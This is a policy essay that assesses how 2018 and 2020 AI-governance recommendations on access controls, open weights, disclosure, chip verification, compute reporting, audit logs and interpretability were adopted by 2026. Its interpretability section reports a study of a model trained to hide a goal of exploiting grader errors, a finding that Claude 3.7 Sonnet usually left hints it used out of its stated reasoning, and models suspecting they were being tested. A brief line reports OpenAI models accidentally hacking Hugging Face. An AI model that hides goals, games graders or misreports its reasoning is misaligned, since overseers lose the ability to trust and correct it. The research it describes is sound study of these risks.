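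When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept secret the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Competition better explains most of these omissions. The parameter count, for example, would have helped a rival company plan its next model but would have been of little use to a fraudster. OpenAI did state its reasons publicly, as Brundage and colleagues had wanted, but it gave both reasons for the whole list, so readers couldn't tell which details it withheld for safety and which for competition.

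In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). By the time OpenAI released its own open-weight models that August, its competition had changed more than the risk of misuse had.

OpenAI has also turned away paying customers, which is better evidence of concern about misuse than charging them for access. In March 2024 it gave a voice-copying tool to a few partners but not to the public, a restriction that Brundage and colleagues had thought might be necessary for such a tool. In September 2026 it said that it would release its Astra model generally but at first give the strongest cyber capabilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But OpenAI also had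 a commercial reason to be careful, because it was preparing to sell shares and wanted to reassure governments and investors.

Central access is graded voluntary. It is now the normal way to offer the most capable American models, and probably would have become so without the malicious-use report. Researchers contributed more to the theory behind it. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should offer controlled use of their systems through the cloud and prevent users from bypassing the controls by modifying or reverse-engineering a model. Shevlane later led the extreme-risk evaluation paper.

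Brundage and colleagues also recorded an objection from some people at their 2017 workshop, who thought the concentration of AI in a few organisations was a bigger threat than any misuse by outsiders. Central access adds to that concentration, since the provider decides who may use the model and for what.

### Open-weight models

The malicious-use report asked whether outsiders would be too far behind to build the same capabilities themselves. If they can catch up quickly and release their own models, central access only delays misuse.

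In section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden noted that publishing a model's weights could greatly help innovation but also let people remove its safeguards. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back with recommendations. OpenAI responded to the consultation and described its experience with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the resulting report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks these models added beyond those of existing technology, and prepare to act if the danger grew.

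This was a reasonable answer in 2024, when the best open models could do much less harm than those of 2026, but it works only if officials keep monitoring open models. President Trump revoked the order six months later, and his administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. Government testers still examine some of them, as CAISI and its British counterpart did with Kimi K3, but the United States has no rule on which test results would lead to a restriction.

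The EU's AI Act exempts developers from some duties if they publish a general-purpose model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends once a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model, including testing and incident reporting.

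That limit makes sense because the most capable open models are the ones most worth testing. But it is hard to enforce, because an order to withdraw a model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that by December 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. With that gap, a staged release as long as GPT-2's would end about six months after an open model caught up.

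The gap in hacking ability may be wider. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), but it published that estimate a week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. Filtering is a useful precaution for an open model because users can't restore missing knowledge as easily as they can turn off refusals. But anyone with suitable data and enough computing power can restore some of it by training the model further.

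No government compared here bans the release of a model just because its weights are open, so this report grades such restrictions "not taken up". However, the EU has binding duties for open models with systemic risk.

### Telling the right people about a flaw

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and publish only after the maker has had time to fix it. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI needed a similar practice, who should be warned, and how long before publication. They also asked what "patching" would mean for an AI system, a question that jailbreaks have since made more pressing.

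Sharing security flaws in AI models is now a voluntary practice, supported by the White House commitments and the companies' bounties. The more urgent problem in 2026 was AI that finds large numbers of flaws in other people's software, which the malicious-use report had treated as a possibility.

Anthropic itself published some discoveries of this kind. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

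Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

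Anthropic published attacks that could not yet hurt anyone and withheld one that might. Of the decisions described here, these two come closest to the risk assessment that Brundage and colleagues had in mind.

The usual deadline for fixing software, often about 90 days, would not have been enough, because these weaknesses are in the mathematics and users have to move to other algorithms. The two companies expected to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, a date they had brought forward from several years away.

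Even a vague announcement can help attackers. Howard argued in 2019 that the hard part of inventing something is often showing that it is possible. Other researchers now know there is something to find, and that AI can find it. But few organisations would hurry to replace their cryptography without being told why. Anthropic and OpenAI also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but not necessarily to publish the details before people have had time to switch.

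Critics accused OpenAI of using secrecy about GPT-2 for publicity. That accusation is harder to make here because Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The public still can't check whether the companies are withholding more than they need to.

### Giving defenders a head start

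Brundage and colleagues also asked whether governments or other institutions could spread AI-based defences widely enough to favour defenders over attackers. They cited a precedent, the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in automated hacking and defence run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. DARPA held another contest between 2023 and 2025, for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Order 14110 required the defence and homeland security departments to complete, within 180 days, pilot projects that used AI to find and fix flaws in critical government systems.

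These efforts were modest until Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had shown that the model could do this by itself in a very wide range of software. In the spring of 2026, instead of releasing it to the public, the company gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

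A head start helps only to the extent that people fix flaws during it. A large technology company can fix a flaw in days, but a hospital or a water utility may take months to install the update, and some old equipment never gets one. Organisations not selected for the head start also remain exposed and may not know what the others have found.

Order 14409 extended the idea in June 2026 with its provision for early release to trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service lists several other measures for defenders:

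- a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to collect information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats;
- more AI tools for defending civilian federal networks;
- security tools and services for states, local authorities and critical infrastructure;
- federal grants for research on finding flaws with AI.

The clearinghouse resembles the centres where companies in one industry share news of cyberattacks, which Brundage and colleagues had proposed as a model for AI. It could help organisations that no developer picks as a partner, provided that warnings reach them quickly and include instructions. The Congressional Research Service raised concerns that the Treasury had not specifically requested money in the 2027 budget to run it, and that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. Early access for defenders and the clearinghouse are both graded voluntary because companies can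 decline to take part.

The US government went against the malicious-use report on export controls. Brundage and colleagues noted that governments had struggled to regulate cryptography through such controls. They feared that officials might treat AI the same way, and advised avoiding export controls or using them very cautiously. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control.

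### What revived the older ideas

Companies kept central access because it was profitable. OpenAI tried two other measures with GPT-2, risk assessment before publication and sharing with trusted groups, and then used them only occasionally. They became prominent again in 2026, when Anthropic limited access to Mythos, OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cyber capabilities, and the two companies withheld their cryptographic findings.

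Brundage and colleagues expected limits on access to come either in response to reports like theirs or "in the aftermath of a significant attack or scandal". Events explain the timing of the limits better than the report does. Models became much better at hacking in the spring of 2026. In July, OpenAI models accidentally hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this and other breaches had led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs. But the restrictions on Mythos came before that incident, so the models' growing ability mattered at least as much as any scandal.

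The report may still have affected the form of the response, mostly through its authors. Amodei and Clark, both now at Anthropic, considered these options in 2018 and tried them in 2019. But private warnings and early access for defenders were standard practice in computer security long before the report, which recommended borrowing from that field. A company with good security advisers could have made the same decisions in 2026 without knowing about the report.

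No one has yet revived Brundage and colleagues' proposal for institutions that would hold back a dangerous result until it was safe to publish, while making sure that its discoverers got the credit. In December 2026, two companies and the US government decided among themselves what to tell the public. No independent body reviewed the decision, and the companies set no date for publishing the rest.

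## Hardware checks, computing resources and software tools for verification

Six of the ten recommendations in the verifiable-claims report were for tools and resources that could make it less necessary to trust companies and officials who decide in private what to disclose: secure chips, detailed measurement of computing power, computers for academics, audit trails, interpretability research and privacy tools. In the 2018 malicious-use report, Brundage and colleagues had already asked whether AI chips could have features that prevent copying or help with audits, and whether anyone could monitor the hardware that AI depends on.

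### Security features in chips

A company may promise that its servers run a particular program and that its staff can't read customers' data. Outsiders can't check this by visiting the building, but a chip can supply evidence through a process called remote attestation. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret key and a secure enclave, an isolated area that the rest of the computer can't read. When a program loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with the key. The outsider then compares the signed fingerprint with that of the program the company promised to run.

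In 2020, enclaves were common on ordinary processors but not on chips specialised for machine learning. Brundage and colleagues cited an experiment in which training a small image model inside an enclave increased the time per pass through the data from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes and reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 90.8%. Of the security features they wanted for AI chips, they thought a guarantee that a model would never leave a given chip was particularly promising.

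Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, added enclaves to its H100 chip in 2022, calling the feature "confidential computing". Apple went further in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, a service that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers that prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection, so independent researchers can check much of Apple's privacy promise.

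The same method could help test models for dangerous capabilities when a developer doesn't want to hand over its model and a government doesn't want to reveal its questions about weapons. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. They ran the model on the questions inside an enclave that neither side could read. They used a small public model and public questions, so the trial showed that the method works but didn't test a frontier model.

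Enclaves give weaker protection against the machine's owner. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys from Intel and AMD processors. The keys let them forge proof that AI work was running under Nvidia's protection. Because the attacker needs physical access to the server, the weakness is tolerable for a bank that rents from a reputable cloud company but serious for an inspector checking a developer that owns its data centre.

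Secure hardware is graded "voluntary". Cloud customers wanted to protect their data, which explains Nvidia's decision better than the 2020 report does. No law discussed here requires a developer to use attestation to prove a safety claim.

### Chips that report their location

Congress has been more interested in where chips are than in what they compute. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can send them through several companies and countries. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the government bureau that enforces the restrictions has too few resources to catch many smugglers.

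One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. Dorsey (2026) noted in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers had already demonstrated such a system on H100s.

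Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. The bill's main provision, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), says that within a year of enactment the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable".

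The department could choose timed signals or settle for inspections. Rehman, who admits to having no legal training, objected that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones. The objection is sensible because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But independent experts had already told Reuters that much of the technology was built into Nvidia's chips.

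Nvidia has also said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. According to a campaign page, *The Chip Security Act*, the bill cannot be read as requiring any of these. That answers the objection to this bill, but the objection still applies to the stricter bill Foster plans for 2027, which would require a chip to have a verified licence before it could connect. Anyone who gained control of the licensing system might be able to disable chips around the world.

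On 30 November 2026, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each chip is. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and provides records for government audits. Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre chips. Three days after the announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

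The grade for location checks is "voluntary", though that could change soon. In early December, negotiators were considering including the bill in the annual defence act, which Trump would find hard to veto. The head of an advocacy group told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

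### Large clusters and foreign cloud customers

A list of large computing clusters would help an auditor notice missing information. If a company's computers could have done far more work than the company reported, the auditor can ask what else the computers were used for.

Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect such a list. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, for machines in one data centre linked by a fast network. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for a model, in

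10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Real training runs often reach around 40% of full speed, so 29 days is more realistic. A cluster of this size with three months of unexplained activity could have trained three unreported models.

The department's 2024 survey and its proposed quarterly reports covered computing clusters as well as models. Both ended when Trump revoked the order, so the grade is "reversed". The EU makes operators of larger data centres report their energy use, but that doesn't show who is training which models.

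The malicious-use report suggested a public database of the world's computing resources, and researchers have since built part of one. In 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published a database of more than 500 AI supercomputers, compiled largely from public sources. They estimated that it covered 10% to 20% of the world's total AI supercomputer performance. Monitoring from outside is evidently possible, but a company that wanted to hide a cluster would have a good chance of succeeding.

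Chip and cluster lists also miss customers who rent computing power from another country. Brundage and colleagues thought cloud companies were a promising place for checks, because each one serves many AI developers and already has some procedures for identifying customers. In Order 14110, Biden asked for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities.

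The department proposed these rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when Trump revoked the order. Trump had first called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers in a January 2021 order meant to combat hacking, so the 2020 report is an unlikely source for the checks, although the duty to report AI training was new in 2023.

The problem has since returned as an export control issue. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee chairman's complaint that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. By then the Commerce Department had new rules on remote access, which Nvidia said it was applying worldwide. The grade for the 2023 version is "reversed", but the new rules revive part of it for a narrower purpose.

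### Measuring the computing power of one project

The 2020 report asked for one detailed account of the computing power used in a project because companies counted it in different ways and outsiders couldn't compare their figures. Comparison is difficult partly because chips can do the same arithmetic at different levels of precision, and an 8-bit operation needs much less hardware than a 64-bit one.

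The closest attempts came from open projects studying environmental impact. In 2022, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues measured the energy used to train BLOOM, a language model built by an international group of researchers, and included idle equipment and the manufacture of the computers. In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, also counted the development work before their final training runs and found that it had about half the environmental impact of those runs.

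Most companies leave earlier research and experiments out when they report the computing used to train a model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million, and noted that this excluded such work. Many readers missed the caveat and took $5.6 million for the cost of the whole project. The leading closed developers usually publish no figure. Adoption is therefore rated voluntary and partial.

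Outsiders estimate instead. Besides the rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens, they can multiply the number of chip-hours by each chip's top speed and by the share of that speed it achieves. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, shows how well this works:

- Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 seconds.
- An H100 can perform up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision normally used for training.
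- Meta's chips achieved 38% to 43% of that speed.

Multiplying these gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% to 24% higher than Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25. Both figures put the model far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but a difference of that size could change whether a smaller model exceeds it.

The EU has since required developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and energy use for the AI Office, unless the AI Act's open-source exemption applies. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, training compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main run. Developers can use either estimation method, as long as they expect the result to be within 30% of the true figure. A reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be as much as 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

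The grade in the EU is "binding". In one way the Act goes well beyond "Toward Trustworthy AI Development", which recommended a single pilot project and did not favor making comprehensive reporting compulsory for everyone. But the documents go to regulators, and the public can't use them to check a company's claims.

### Computers for academics

Academics have less reason than a developer's employees to rate its model favorably, but they need computing power to test it. The 2020 report argued that public funding for computing power would let them repeat companies' experiments, build open alternatives and run large automated tests.

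In January 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Order 14110 gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to start a pilot, and it did so on time, using government machines and computing donated by companies. Britain announced £300 million for its own AI Research Resource at the time of the Bletchley summit. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025.

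| | Money | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, as proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | A national network of computers, data and software |
| NAIRR pilot, from 2024 | Existing federal resources and donations, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft | Shared among hundreds of projects |
| NAIRR operations centre, planned in 2025 | Up to $35 million over five years | Coordination, not new chips |
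| UK AI Research Resource, first phase | £300 million, of which £225 million for Isambard-AI | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI, and a smaller machine in Cambridge |
| One training run: Llama 3.1, largest model | About $62 million at $2 per chip-hour | Up to 16,384 Nvidia chips; 30.84 million chip-hours |

Isambard-AI's chips are of the same generation as those Meta used. Repeating Meta's run would take about 236 days if all of the chips did nothing else, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 20 months. Companies' newest models are larger still, so no British university could train another frontier model to check a claim about how one learned something.

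Academics can study a model in many ways without repeating its training, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. A few dozen chips are enough for serious experiments on an open-weight model. The shortage of computing power matters most for questions about the training itself, such as whether a certain method tends to produce deceptive models.

Britain and the United States each earn a partial grade because they provided more computing, but mostly to support science and national competitiveness. Britain came closest to supporting verification when it promised its new testing institute priority access to the machines. In 2024 a new British government shelved a planned £500 million expansion, then promised in 2025 to expand the country's public computing resource twentyfold by 2030. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute,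 without guaranteeing the money to build it.

The 2020 report deserves little credit for NAIRR. It cited earlier campaigners for a national research cloud, including John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford.

### Audit trails

An audit trail lets investigators reconstruct what happened, as a flight recorder does after a plane crash. If a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose, the log should show which version was running, what information it received and whether a doctor overrode it. A log of development could show whether a company really ran a safety test before release. A log must also be hard to alter afterwards to be convincing.

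The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the companies that make or use them must normally keep the logs for at least six months. The grade is "binding", but most developers and users won't have to comply until December 2027, partly because the European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards, including one on logging. The 2020 report's fifth recommendation was addressed to such bodies. The Commission's own expert group had already asked for traceable systems in 2019, and the Commission included logging in its 2021 proposal, so the idea did not depend on the report.

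Brundage and colleagues also wanted any such standards to be free, since researchers and small firms may not be able to pay for them. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of two non-profits that had sought free access to toy safety standards, because those standards formed part of EU law. The same reasoning should help people who want free access to AI standards.

The logging duty doesn't cover general-purpose models as such. Signatories of the code of practice must keep safety documentation for ten years, but a company's written account of its own tests is easier to edit in the company's favor than an automatic log.

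### Interpretability in release decisions

Tests show how a model behaves in the situations that testers think of. Interpretability research could help an auditor find out why it behaves that way, for example by identifying internal signals that are active when a model is lying. The 2020 report recommended that developers and funders support this research.

In an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The goal was to exploit known errors in the system that graded the model's answers. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Interpretability tools helped, but some of the successful teams also found important clues by searching the training data, so the experiment is stronger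 evidence for giving auditors this kind of access than for any single tool.

Anthropic has used these methods before releases, for example to weaken the signals linked to Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested. Such work can expose problems that ordinary tests miss, but it can't yet show that a model has no hidden goals. None of the laws discussed here requires it before a release. Google DeepMind's researchers reported in 2025 that one popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and they made it a lower priority.

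Brundage and colleagues warned that a clear but inaccurate explanation could create "unjustified trust". Anthropic found an example in 2025 when it gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, so an auditor who relied on that reasoning would often have had the wrong explanation for the model's answer.

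Governments have paid for some of this research, and Trump's AI plan of July 2025 called for more. The grade is "voluntary" for funding and "partial" for use in release decisions.

### Privacy tools

Privacy-preserving machine learning can let a company learn from data without exposing the people in it. In federated learning, the data stays on each phone or in each hospital, and only updates to the model leave. Encrypted computation lets a model work on data that the model's owner can't read, but it can be very slow. Differential privacy adds random noise and gives outsiders a number to check.

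Brundage and colleagues illustrated the noise with a survey. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second flip decides the answer. Suppose a fraction p of people would honestly answer yes. The expected share of yes answers is then

½p + ¼.

A person whose true answer is yes says yes 75% of the time, compared with 25% for a person whose true answer is no. If 35% of people say yes, then p, the share whose true answer is yes, is about 20%, but nobody can tell whether a particular yes was honest. The privacy loss, written ε, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between 75% and 25%, which is ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means better privacy.

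In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2). Google said the model was roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. That gap in usefulness explains why companies seldom train their leading models this way.

The seventh recommendation also asked for common standards. Order 14110 gave NIST a year to write guidelines for evaluating differential-privacy guarantees, and NIST published the final version in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. Privacy tools are graded "voluntary". Nothing in particular suggests that officials took the idea from the 2020 report, since the US Census Bureau had already adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census.

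### Why testing moved faster

Technical difficulty explains part of the delay. Nobody knows how to read a model's goals reliably from its weights, and it is hard to build an enclave that is resistant to tampering by its owner. Testing models was easier to begin, because a tester in 2023 could start with a user account, some difficult questions and an expert to judge the answers. But difficulty can't explain why so few companies published full details of their computing, since they already keep records of chip use to manage their costs.

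It also helped to make a specific organization responsible. The 2020 report addressed its hardware recommendations to "industry and academia" and "one or more AI labs", so any particular company could leave the work to others. When Biden gave the National Science Foundation and NIST specific tasks with deadlines, they finished them, and the results outlasted his order. Cluster reporting also had an agency and a deadline, but it failed because the next president didn't want it.

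The best explanation is a lack of demand. Companies needed dangerous-capability tests to apply their own safety policies, and governments had set up institutes to run them. Few people who could have required a signed record of what a cluster had computed asked for one. Brundage and colleagues had warned that the existence of such mechanisms would not ensure that consumers, citizens or policymakers demanded them.

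Chip tracking shows how much political demand affects which verification tools are adopted. Nvidia had much of the technology in 2025, but it made its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for foreign cloud companies only the day before Congress first questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Legislators wanted to keep chips out of China, so the resulting tool shows where a chip is. Checking what a developer has trained on a chip would also require attestation and reliable logs, and no bill before Congress in early December was known to require that combination.
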